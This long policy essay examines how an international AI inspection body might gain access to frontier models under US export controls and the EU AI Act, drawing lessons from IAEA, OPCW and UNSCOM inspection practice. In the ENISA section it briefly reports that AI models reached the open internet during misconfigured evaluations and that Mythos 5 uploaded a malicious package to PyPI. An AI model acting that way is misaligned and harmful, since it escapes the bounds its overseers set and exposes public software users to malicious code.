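An international AI body would almost certainly be a "foreign person" under US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines that term to include international organisations and foreign governments, and it means the same as "foreign national". The Export Control Reform Act, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 4801. Definitions*, has the same wording. A headquarters in New York would not help, because an international organisation counts as foreign wherever it has its offices. The body's American employees would not be foreign persons, but they could not pass controlled technology on to their colleagues, so they would be of limited use to an international panel.

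On its face, the June letter also covered Britain's AI Security Institute, an agency of a close ally. The institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

The legal risk grows with the depth of access. Even on the Harvard Law Review's sceptical reading, access to the weights is probably a release of technology. The government therefore has its weakest case against a foreign inspector who types questions into a model. Its case is much stronger against an inspector with white-box access or the developer's source code, the kind of access needed for a ruling on continued training. The rules are unclear about an inspector who studies a model's internals through an interface without receiving the weights.

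The United States has had no working general export control on model weights since May 2025, when the Commerce Department announced that it would drop the Biden administration's rule. An inspector might therefore work without a licence for months and then lose access within hours.

The letter of 26 June also offers a way around this, because it exempted named organisations and their foreign staff. A government that signed an agreement could put the international body on such a list. The exemption would be much more useful if the agreement also required notice and published reasons before anyone withdrew it.

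### What EU law has allowed since August

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission powers over the most capable models, which it could begin using on 2 August 2026. Article 91 allows it to demand documents and information from developers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power as the foundation of enforcement, since the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information about how companies trained their models and what the models can do.

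The European Commission's *Article 92* goes further and lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, though the office must first consult a board of member states. It may do this to judge compliance when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the EU's scientific panel. Beforehand, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards. A formal request for access must include the reasons, a deadline and the possible fines.

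*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the practical details of the European Commission's access. The access may cover source code, model weights and the computers that host the model, and it may extend to everything the company's own employees can reach. On paper, the Commission can ask for roughly the access needed for a ruling on continued training, and for more than outside evaluators usually get.

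The Commission may also order a company to stop logging what the testers do. This prevents the company from learning the tests and preparing its next model for them. But companies also use logs to catch theft, so a developer might reasonably want the testers to be supervised in some other way.

The outside experts who carry out evaluations for the Commission must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols. When it appoints them, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. A company can object that an expert is unqualified or not independent, but the Commission decides. EU officials also have a treaty duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave office.

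The European Commission can fine a company that refuses access or gives misleading information up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under *Article 101*. For a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The Commission can also act urgently to keep a model off the European market if it sees a risk of serious damage and has preliminary evidence of a breach.

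These powers would be hard to use against a developer whose own government had forbidden it to comply. If the Commission had demanded access to Mythos 5 under Article 92 while the June directive was in force, Anthropic would have faced US penalties for granting access and a possible EU fine for refusing. Article 101 applies to companies that fail to give access "intentionally or negligently". Anthropic would presumably have argued that its refusal was neither, but no one has tested that argument.

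Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and leaves national security to the member states. The Act therefore gives the Commission no power over a version built only for the Pentagon, or over the classified test that the US government uses to decide which models it should see first. The Commission's strongest threat is to exclude a model from Europe, which matters less to a company that is still training the model or does not plan to sell it there.

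### What ENISA received

On 1 July the Commission admitted that Anthropic's offer "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September.

According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, ENISA got access to Mythos about five months after its announcement, and to Astra after about a week. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic because OpenAI was releasing Astra, whereas Anthropic has never made Mythos generally available. ENISA may also have learned from the first negotiation how to handle the second.

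The directive also explains less of the delay than it first seems to. The reported offer came on 1 June and the confirmation on 10 September, 101 days later. The controls were in force for 18 of those days, and another 72 passed after Commerce lifted them. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes much of the wait to months of argument over the nature and scope of the access. But it also notes that Mythos 5 stayed with approved American organisations when the controls ended. Anthropic had just promised to work with Washington on protocols for Mythos, so the US government may have kept an informal say. Nobody involved has publicly explained why the process took all summer.

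Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which configuration of Mythos ENISA is testing, so it is unclear which safeguards are switched on. ENISA may use the model only for defensive purposes, which suits finding holes in European networks but may not suit measuring how much damage the model could do. The secure testing platform that the Commission is building with its Joint Research Centre was not due until the end of 2026, so ENISA must have started with another arrangement. According to The Next Web, it is unclear what would happen if the tests uncovered a serious problem.

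Even if ENISA had tested the model, it would not have learned everything. The day before the Commission's confirmation, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured evaluations, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. These incidents happened in Anthropic's own tests, which ENISA did not observe.

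### Whose agreement counted?

The Commission thanked Anthropic for its "constructive collaboration" and has not said that it used Article 92. ENISA got the model through a company programme for defenders, and it does not enforce the AI Act. The AI Office does, and RUSI observes that AI companies are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator. The EU's new powers may have made Anthropic more willing to settle the terms, since ENISA got the model about five weeks after the powers took effect, but the Commission has not said whether they had that effect.

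Britain's experience suggests that legal power alone may not secure access. Its AI Security Institute relies on companies' agreement, yet it was testing Mythos months before ENISA could. The British had an established working relationship with Anthropic and experience handling unreleased models. An international body would probably start in the EU's position, with a new mandate and no such record.

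Access always required the company's agreement, but that was not always enough. Anthropic had made its offer before the directive, and for 18 days it could not lawfully have honoured that offer without a licence. OpenAI's willingness was sufficient, and no government objection to its offer came to light. Before requesting its first model, an international body would therefore need the developer to commit to providing access and the developer's government to commit to not blocking it.

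Both commitments would also have to cover future models. By September Anthropic had produced a newer version, Mythos 5.1, and the Commission's spokesperson said ENISA did not have it. According to an insider cited by Techzine, the British institute did not have it either.

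## How does the IAEA inspect nuclear plants without giving away their secrets?

Nuclear inspectors work on standing terms, whereas the EU had to negotiate access to each American model separately. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna organisation linked to the UN, has inspection agreements with more than 180 states, and the published text of these agreements includes the secrecy rules. Its inspectors regularly enter plants owned by competing companies, including some whose machines are both trade secrets and classified.

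*The Agency's Safeguards System* (IAEA, 1968), an early set of general rules, already sets out the basic approach. The agency asks for the minimum information it needs, and an employee who learns an industrial secret may tell only the Director General and colleagues whom the Director General has authorised. Later agreements added detail and, after a failure in Iraq, gave inspectors much wider access.

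### What the inspectors count

The IAEA's safeguards, a system of declarations, measurements and inspections, have a narrow purpose. Under the 1972 model agreement, INFCIRC/153, inspectors must find out in good time whether a state has diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from peaceful use. The agency sets that quantity at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb.

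The method is mostly bookkeeping. The operator divides the plant into areas and records what enters and leaves each one. From time to time the staff measure what is actually there, and inspectors check their work. The gap between the two is the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

If an area starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg, its books should show 510 kg. If the staff measure 509.2 kg, then 0.8 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA's formal result is this figure with its margin of error, and inspectors must judge whether the error alone could explain the gap. Seals and cameras guard against tampering between visits.

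Counting nuclear material has limits, because at a plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. But the inspector only needs to know what went in and what came out, not why the plant is efficient.

### The secrecy rules of 1972

Paragraph 5 of the model agreement obliges the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It may not pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person, except staff who need the information for their work and the Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee the agency. Both get only as much as the job requires. The Board exception matters because the governors are diplomats who report to their capitals, and a rival of the inspected state may well have a seat.

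Under paragraph 8, the agency may require only the minimum information it needs to do its work. If a state regards a plant's design as particularly sensitive, inspectors must be willing to read it on the state's premises. The state then doesn't have to send a copy to Vienna, as long as the papers stay available for another look. An AI company could offer inspectors the same arrangement for its training records without any new technology.

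Under a related provision, a state may ask the agency to draw a boundary around a step in the plant's process that involves commercial secrets. Inspectors then measure what crosses the boundary without examining the step itself.

Paragraph 9 gives states a say in which inspectors they admit. The agency proposes an inspector by name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to accept. If it objects, the agency must propose someone else. If a state keeps refusing, the matter can go to the Board, but the state doesn't have to accept any particular person. The state may also send escorts with the inspectors, provided the escorts don't delay them.

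Safeguards are looser for military uses. A state may withdraw material from safeguards for a military purpose other than explosives, such as submarine fuel. It must tell the agency the total quantity and composition of the material, but the agency neither approves the activity nor receives classified knowledge of it. Australia and Brazil, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, have been negotiating the first such arrangements. A similar exemption in an AI agreement would let a government move a model into a military programme that inspectors could not examine. Because models are easy to copy, the civilian version could stay in place with no sign of the transfer.

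The IAEA's statute also prohibits staff from disclosing industrial secrets, and they sign confidentiality undertakings that still apply after they leave. The agency grades safeguards information by sensitivity and limits access to each grade to those who need it. The worst penalty the agency itself can impose for a leak is dismissal, which is mild compared with the prison terms that national secrecy laws allow.

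### Managed access

The 1972 rules had a serious gap because inspectors mostly went to places that the state had declared. Iraq built a secret weapons programme partly on a site they visited regularly, in buildings they had no right to enter. The Director General reported Iraq's non-compliance to the Board in August 1991. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, trace the five years of proposals that followed and the 1996 and 1997 talks that produced the stronger Additional Protocol. States dropped some proposals, including one for the agency to verify certain imports. Negotiators treated managed access and the protection of information as separate issues.

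Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors may go to any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They may wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles, which can reveal past work with nuclear material. States previously had to accept each inspector explicitly, but under the protocol an official approved by the IAEA counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months.

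In return, Article 7 gives states a right to managed access. A state may ask for arrangements that protect commercially sensitive information, prevent the spread of weapons know-how or meet safety rules. The state can choose the method, such as covering equipment or fixing the inspectors' route, but the arrangements may not stop the agency from doing what is necessary to give "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. If the state and the inspectors disagree about whether that assurance is still possible, nobody at the site can settle the dispute, and it goes to the Board.

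Brazil tested this kind of bargain in 2004, although it had not signed the protocol. It put panels around the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant at Resende and refused to let inspectors see them, saying the design was its own. Some analysts suspected that Brazil wanted to hide the design's foreign origins. After months of argument, the agency accepted a compromise that let inspectors examine the pipes, valves and connections around the machines but not the machines themselves. This answered the safeguards question without requiring the agency to settle whether Brazil's reason for secrecy was honest.

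In 2015, Iranian staff took samples at Parchin, an Iranian military site, while the IAEA monitored them. The IAEA said it could vouch for the samples, but members of the US Congress complained that they couldn't read the terms of the arrangement, which were confidential under the same rules that protect other inspected states. An AI body with good secrecy rules should expect the same complaint, because protecting evidence more strictly makes its work harder for outsiders to check.

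Article 15 requires a "stringent regime" for protecting confidential information, which the Board must approve and periodically review. The regime has to cover how staff handle information, the confidentiality terms of their employment, and what happens after a suspected breach.

### A centrifuge plant

Enrichment plants are the closest nuclear parallel to an AI company, because their most valuable asset is a design that has both commercial and dangerous uses. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and weapons need about 90%. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards, and operators link thousands of centrifuges in chains called cascades to repeat the separation. The same machines can make reactor fuel or weapons material, depending largely on how the operator connects them.

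A centrifuge's secrets are inside its casing, in the rotor's materials, bearings and speed. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, where they became a basis of the country's weapons programme. Khan was an employee, not an inspector, but his theft made centrifuge owners wary of letting anyone look inside.

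Inspectors also had little time to detect cheating. Producing one significant quantity of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort. A plant with a capacity of a million SWU a year could do that in two days if its operator rearranged everything for the purpose. Realistically, an operator who cheated would use a few cascades and take longer, but monthly visits on a known date would still be of little use.

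If inspectors stay outside a centrifuge plant's cascade halls, they can measure only declared uranium, and an operator might feed in and remove undeclared uranium inside. But letting inspectors come and go freely might reveal the centrifuges' design. Between 1980 and 1983, six countries with centrifuge technology worked on this problem with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. The six were Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany.

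The project's solution was limited-frequency unannounced access. At routine visits, inspectors weigh the uranium cylinders and measure their enrichment outside the cascade halls. They can also ask to enter the halls without warning, and the operator must let them in within two hours. At a plant with a capacity of up to a million SWU a year, they do this four to twelve times annually. Escorts take them along an agreed route, where they look for new pipes, extra points for feeding or withdrawing gas, and other signs that the cascades no longer match the declared layout. They can also take radiation readings from the outside of the pipes, but the centrifuge casings stay closed.

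Two hours gives an operator time to cover a sensitive display but not to rebuild a cascade. The visits deter cheating because the operator can't predict them. Suppose an operator needs to run the plant in an altered way for a month, and inspectors make twelve visits at random times in a year. The chance that at least one visit falls in that month is 1 − (11/12)^12, or about 65%. With four visits it is only 29%. If the operator needs two months, the chance rises to 89% with twelve visits and 52% with four. Routine measurements outside the halls further raise the chance of detection.

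Later techniques focused inspections even more narrowly on whether a plant was enriching uranium beyond the permitted level. From the 1990s, inspectors wiped surfaces in and around the halls to collect the tiny particles that centrifuge plants leak, because even one highly enriched particle is hard to account for if a plant has kept to its limit. The agency sends these samples to laboratories under code numbers so that the analysts don't know which plant they came from. Inspectors have also used detectors on the pipes that show little more than whether the gas exceeds the permitted level. Russia, China and the IAEA later worked out their own arrangement for Russian-supplied centrifuges at a plant in China, so the approach isn't confined to Western allies.

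The project succeeded partly because its members all owned the technology and had something to gain from checks on one another, and partly because physical evidence from outside the secret part of a plant could answer its question. But it covered only declared plants. Inspectors with perfect access to a known cascade hall would have learned nothing about Fordow, the enrichment site Iran was building inside a mountain when Western governments exposed it in 2009. The agency relies partly on intelligence from governments to find hidden sites.

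### Chemical inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects private companies on a larger scale, because ordinary chemical plants handle substances that could go into weapons. Its treaty includes an *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which covers the handling of information, staff conduct, the protection of sensitive sites during inspections, and breaches. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The Director-General can discipline a staff member who leaks and, in serious cases, waive the person's immunity so that a national court can act. The organisation isn't liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that loses a formula this way can't claim damages from it.

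Disputes between a member state and the organisation over breaches go to a confidentiality commission, whose members the states nominate. States have apparently never sent it a case. This could mean that the rules work well, or that states prefer to complain about suspected leaks through diplomats.

The policy that applies the annex sorts information into three levels, from "restricted" to "highly protected". The states revised it in *Amendments to the OPCW Policy on Confidentiality* (OPCW, 2017). Inspectors may not seek, record or keep confidential information unrelated to the treaty. If they see some by accident, they may not write it down in any form or pass it on, and must treat it as highly protected unless the state decides otherwise. The amendments also extended the rules to consultants and contractors, and to fact-finding missions that are not formally inspections.

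The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own form of managed access for challenge inspections, in which one state can demand an inspection of any site in another. The inspected state can't refuse, but it has up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let it inside the perimeter. It may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. It may also limit the analysis of samples to the presence or absence of chemicals that the treaty lists. The inspectors' instruments can compare a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and display only the matches, so a company's other products stay private.

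These terms are generous and precise, but no state had invoked them by the mid-2020s, so nobody knows how well they would work in a confrontation. Some of them would also be useless at an AI company. For example, a chemical plant can log off its computers and still show inspectors its tanks, but inspectors at an AI company would need to examine the computers themselves.

### What the United States keeps back

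The countries with the most important AI companies have the lightest obligations under the nuclear system. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, the United States and China don't have to accept safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but each voluntarily offered some civilian plants. The American offer leaves out activities of direct significance to national security. When the United States joined the Additional Protocol in 2009, it kept the right to exclude any place or information it decides is connected with such activities, and to use managed access around those activities.

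The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) controls what information about civilian plants leaves the country. Under its rule *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency*, it normally forwards what licensees submit for the IAEA. A company may ask the NRC not to send a particularly sensitive document, but must identify the sensitive passage and give its reasons. The NRC then weighs the company's competitive position against the US promise to cooperate with the IAEA. If it grants the request, it chooses a place in the United States where IAEA inspectors can read the document. For some categories of information, it may refuse the IAEA access entirely if the US agreements with the agency allow it.

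Under the rule, a company that persuades the NRC not to publish a document must still make a separate request to keep it from being sent to the IAEA. American officials could adopt this for AI without much difficulty, and it would stop companies from treating a confidential inspector's request as a request to publish. But if an AI agreement included the nuclear system's security exclusion, either government could withhold its most capable models from inspection.

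### Leaks and accusations of leaks

Some breaches are undisputed. The IAEA's quarterly reports on Iran are supposed to go only to member states, but they regularly reach the press within hours. In 2012 hackers calling themselves Parastoo broke into an old IAEA server and published the contact details of more than 100 experts. In 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. The following year, internal documents leaked from the OPCW's investigation of an alleged chemical attack at Douma, Syria. The organisation's inquiry into the leak blamed two former inspectors who had disagreed with how the investigation reached its conclusions.

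None of these leaks exposed a company's industrial secrets. There is apparently no proven public case of an IAEA inspector passing on a plant's design, though a successful spy might never have been detected. The documented failures came from member states, hackers and unhappy staff. An AI body should worry particularly about unhappy staff, because its experts would disagree over judgements much less certain than the weight of a uranium cylinder, and one who was overruled might feel justified in publishing the evidence.

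Iran's accusations are much more serious. Article 5 of its agreement with the IAEA contains the standard promise to protect confidential information, and Iran has for years accused the agency of breaking it, including by revealing the names of scientists who were later assassinated. In June 2025, as the agency's Board was finding Iran in breach of its obligations, Iranian media published what they described as captured Israeli documents and claimed these showed the agency passing scientists' names to Israel. Israel attacked Iran the next day and killed several nuclear scientists. Within weeks, Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency.

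No evidence independent of Iran has confirmed the claim, and Iran had strong reasons to discredit the agency that week. Israeli intelligence also had other ways to learn the names. But the IAEA could not easily disprove the claim, because its rules stop it from publishing who saw which file. A body that holds secrets should therefore keep tamper-resistant records of access and agree in advance on a neutral party who could examine them after an accusation.

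Iran has also used its right to reject inspectors against the agency. It barred two in 2010, saying they had given false information, and in 2023 it removed several of the agency's most experienced inspectors at once. Each rejection is lawful, but an AI agreement could limit the damage by capping the share of inspectors a state can reject each year without giving reasons.

### Could AI inspectors work this way?

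In 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like an IAEA, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres was receptive to an agency on that model. Belfield has proposed a similar International AI Agency. Krawec (2026) notes in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that critics have usually rejected the comparison in general terms, citing differences in technology, enforcement and the role of states.

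Krawec takes no side and goes through 24 of the agency's verification tools one by one. Many depend on measuring nuclear material, but several don't. She rates a public database of open-source information, like the one IAEA analysts use, as highly feasible for AI. Voluntary reporting by developers gets a medium rating. A confidential inventory of a data centre's hardware, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that plants submit, gets a low rating because no authority exists to require it. The ratings are her own judgements, but they are discouraging for a body that needs secret evidence, because the database contains only public information and the inventory, which would reach private information, has to wait for an agency.

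Much of the answer depends on what the inspectors are asking. Questions about AI vary a great deal in whether anyone can answer them from outside the secret part:

| Question for an AI body | Closest existing practice | What the inspector has to see |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips does the company have? | Inventory of nuclear material | Buildings, hardware lists |
| Did a training run stay within the agreed size? | Material balance, unannounced visits | Power use, records of computing |
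| Did the company run the tests it promised? | Seals, cameras, documents read on site | Test records |
| Can the model help with a listed danger? | Chemical analysis that shows only listed matches | Answers to set tests, with filters off |
| Will the model behave safely once it is beyond the tests? | None | Possibly its internals and training records |

The IAEA model fits the first two rows quite well, and the centrifuge arrangement is a good guide to the practical terms. An inspector could enter a data centre at short notice, follow an agreed route and compare the cabling with the declared layout without reading any code. In the next two rows, the inspector can use a fixed list of questions, though somebody has to keep it up to date and companies would try to train for it. The IAEA model fails in the last row. A detector on a pipe will show that uranium is enriched to 90%, which is weapons-grade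 whatever the operator intends, but no detector can settle whether an AI model is safe. The evidence could be anywhere in the weights or the records. The rule of minimum information depends on the inspector being able to list in advance what is necessary, and at present nobody can do that for the safety of an AI system.

Safeguards inspections are also the wrong comparison for a panel that rules on whether AI training may continue. Safeguards inspectors check whether nuclear material has gone missing. National regulators decide whether a reactor is safe to run, and they see its full design and can shut it down. The IAEA publishes safety standards and sends review teams to countries that invite them, but under its 1968 rules it may not even ask a state to stop building or running a plant unless its Board explicitly decides so. The panel would therefore be doing a national regulator's job with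 an international inspector's access.

Leaked AI models would also do more harm than leaked centrifuge designs, and do it sooner. Pakistan needed years and an industrial effort to turn stolen centrifuge drawings into weapons material, but a stolen model is ready to run. Slow negotiations are a problem too. The six centrifuge countries took about three years to agree on their terms, and AI methods are improving so quickly that a chip limit set at the start of such talks could be badly out of date by the end.

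Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA and was a candidate for UN Secretary-General in 2026, told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that July that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance (*Grossi Came Out Against Global Control of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He thought the world of algorithms was too complex for anyone to put Russia, China and the United States "in one bag" and pretend to govern it. He wanted a practical approach based on some common criteria, and said it was very important to work with the leading companies, as the IAEA does with Russia's Rosatom, to obtain certain minimum guarantees. The headline goes further than his words, since he didn't reject inspections or even mention them. He also needed the votes of Washington, Moscow and Beijing, which gave him reasons to avoid proposing controls on their companies.

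His remarks in April help explain the doubt. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidates Series* (2026), he argued that international agencies work very well when they have a well-defined objective that member states agree on, citing civil aviation and shipping. He said people were talking about an agency for AI, but called that a bigger debate. By his test, an agency that counted chips and checked declared training runs would have a better chance of working than one that judged whether models were safe.

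## What happens when governments give intelligence to international inspectors?

The IAEA relies partly on governments' intelligence to find sites that a state has not declared. Governments usually share this intelligence under originator control, the rule that whoever supplied it decides who else may see it. The rule protects their sources, which makes them more willing to share. But it can leave an international body with evidence it isn't allowed to show to its own members or to the state it accuses.

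The IAEA's statute asks members for whatever information they judge helpful, so a government can hand over the incriminating part of a file and withhold the rest. The agency weighs what it receives alongside everything else it knows about a state. Its staff explained this approach to member governments at six meetings in 2014 while preparing the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Russia led the critics, who feared that Western intelligence services would steer the agency's judgements. The Additional Protocol gives accused states some protection, because the agency may not draw a conclusion from an inconsistency until the state has had a chance to explain it.

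### Satellite pictures of North Korea

In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first list of nuclear material, including a little plutonium that it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990. It also let inspectors take samples, apparently without realising how much a laboratory could learn from them. A former inspector recalls in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the American government laboratory PNNL, that the agency had only just acquired the sampling technique through its work in Iraq. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, and the plutonium did not match the waste.

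The United States then supplied satellite pictures that suggested where the missing waste might be. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, identified the supplier to the UN Security Council only as "a third party" (IAEA, 1993). In September 1992, two agency officials had visited a building near the plutonium plant. Their hosts told them it had one storey, and they saw only military stores. Satellite pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey that landscaping now hid. Pictures from that autumn showed a second site being covered with earth, trees and shrubs. Its layout resembled a waste store near Baghdad that the agency knew well.

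The agency's own samples had already cast doubt on North Korea's declaration, so it did not have to take the pictures on trust. The pictures showed it where to look next. In February 1993 the staff presented them to the Board of Governors in closed session, and the Board called for access to the two sites without a vote. The former inspector remembers this as the first time the Board had seen such a presentation about a single country.

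North Korea replied that the sites were military, and on 12 March it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A week later the IAEA offered to discuss arrangements that would protect military secrets there, but North Korea still refused an inspection. On 1 April, almost eleven months after the original declaration, the Board found North Korea in breach of its obligations. The inspectors had not obtained samples from either site and could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams, which would have been an accounting violation, or kilograms, which might have been enough for a bomb.

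### Forged letters about uranium

Ten years later, the agency received intelligence that turned out to be false. Several governments gave it documents that described a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. Both countries denied the sale when the agency questioned them. The agency compared the form, format, contents and signatures of the documents with those of genuine correspondence from Niger's government, and consulted outside experts. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix as director general in 1997, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic (IAEA, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*).

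The check was fairly easy once the IAEA had the documents, but it got them very late. Britain had published its concern about Iraqi interest in foreign uranium the previous autumn, and President Bush repeated the claim in January. According to the CIA's declassified memo *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), the United States handed over the documents only in February, after the IAEA asked for information. American officials warned the inspectors of their doubts, and the CIA did not dispute ElBaradei's conclusion, but the invasion began 13 days after his report.

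Britain stood by its claim that Iraq had sought uranium, saying that it had other intelligence. The Foreign Office told a parliamentary committee that it had no intelligence of British origin on Niger to pass to the agency. Under originator control, a service can't pass on intelligence it received from another service without that service's consent, which can stop even a willing government from helping inspectors. ElBaradei could therefore show that the papers were forged but could not test whatever other intelligence Britain had.

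The same report covered Iraq's attempts to buy large quantities of high-strength aluminium tubes, which American officials believed were for centrifuges. The inspectors studied design papers, procurement records and samples and interviewed the engineers. They traced the tubes' exact dimensions to a rocket that Iraq had been trying to copy since before 1987, and concluded that the tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges. An intelligence service could easily make a similar mistake about AI chips, correctly identifying a shipment but misjudging its purpose.

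### The inspectors who collected for Washington

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA checked the nuclear part, and the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) checked the rest. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and paid their salaries. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), a British investigation into the 2003 war, that UNSCOM teams flew in through an American base in Bahrain, where they were briefed before each inspection and debriefed afterward. Some inspectors came from intelligence services and did both jobs at once.

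UNSCOM had understandable reasons for wanting the help. Iraq denied having a biological weapons programme until 1995, when UNSCOM got an admission, and its security units moved evidence around the country ahead of the inspectors. Time reported that Scott Ritter, a leading inspector, persuaded Israel's intelligence agency to provide scanners, which inspectors carried in backpacks to listen to those units.

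The United States also installed equipment at UNSCOM's request to intercept coded Iraqi radio messages. It gave UNSCOM's chairman and his American deputy the parts about banned weapons and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. The rest included information about Saddam Hussein's guards, and newspapers reported in January 1999 that it had helped American forces choose targets when they bombed Iraq the previous month.

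Another operation reportedly went ahead without UNSCOM's knowledge. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a Washington Post report that American technicians hid antennas in the equipment that carried pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. The antennas picked up Iraqi military communications unrelated to banned weapons. American spokesmen would not comment, and UNSCOM's past and present chairmen denied knowing about it.

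The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002* traces the decision to replace UNSCOM to the allegations of bias and spying. Iraq had already stopped cooperating and had other reasons to keep inspectors out, so the scandal only partly explains the four-year gap in inspections that followed. During that time, nobody on the ground could check foreign intelligence services' beliefs about Iraq, many of which were wrong.

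### One-way traffic

Blix came out of retirement to run the successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Under the United Nations (2000) organisational plan, most staff would be UN employees who could take no instructions from any government. Only Blix and a single office would receive intelligence. The head of that office would assess each item critically and share sensitive material only with Blix and the people he named. Intelligence had to flow "one-way only", to UNMOVIC, although staff could ask suppliers for clarification and tell them what kind of information would help.

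Originator control continued after the reform. In *Anticipating Inspections*, a June 2000 interview in Arms Control Today, Blix said suppliers would decide how widely each item could be shared and whether using it in an inspection might expose a source. He expected a lot of bad information because he thought there was almost as much disinformation in the world as valid information. He said he would dismiss any employee he found working for another agency.

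He also hired from more countries. The Mail & Guardian counted 44, about three times as many as UNSCOM had drawn on. Only 27 of the 270 staff were American, while 25 were French and 22 were Russian.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, thought the one-way rule went too far. Inspectors who find a suspicious machine need to ask the country that exported it for its records, and that country may want to prosecute the exporter. Intelligence agencies that never hear whether a tip was any good can't improve the next one. Blix didn't follow the rule strictly. He told the Iraq Inquiry that his staff probably let the suppliers of intelligence know what they had found at a site.

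Intelligence sharing led to at least one real find. Blix recalled in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* that a tip led UNMOVIC to a stash of documents in private hands. He couldn't tell whether Iraq was hiding its archives in private homes or one scientist had taken work home, and the inspectors never found a second stash. In early 2003, the US secretary of state presented American intelligence on Iraq's weapons to the Security Council. Blix responded with caution that proved justified, saying in *Report by Hans Blix* that inspectors had to base their reports on evidence they could examine themselves.

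### Evidence the accused could not keep

In 2005 the IAEA learned that an American intelligence service had obtained a file on Iran of over a thousand pages, including reports, letters, videos and engineering drawings. The papers described work on high explosives, converting uranium, and fitting a new payload into the nose of a missile, so if they were genuine, Iran had been working on a bomb.

The agency showed Iran some of this material between February and May 2008, and Iran replied with a 117-page assessment. Iran confirmed some names of people, places and organisations but called the documents forgeries, mostly because of faults in their form and format. It asked for the originals, or at least copies. ElBaradei (2008) said in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* that the agency had received much of the material only in electronic form and did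 not have permission to give Iran copies. He thought that releasing documents containing no weapons know-how would help the investigation, and in a later statement he called on the supplying governments to allow it.

Iran's complaint had some merit, because a state can hardly show that a document is forged if it isn't allowed to study it. The agency couldn't repeat its Niger method of comparing suspect papers with genuine ones, because only Iran could supply genuine Iranian papers. But ElBaradei said that Iran had failed to give the agency the documents, interviews and explanations it wanted. Originator control gave Iran a respectable reason not to answer, whether or not it could have.

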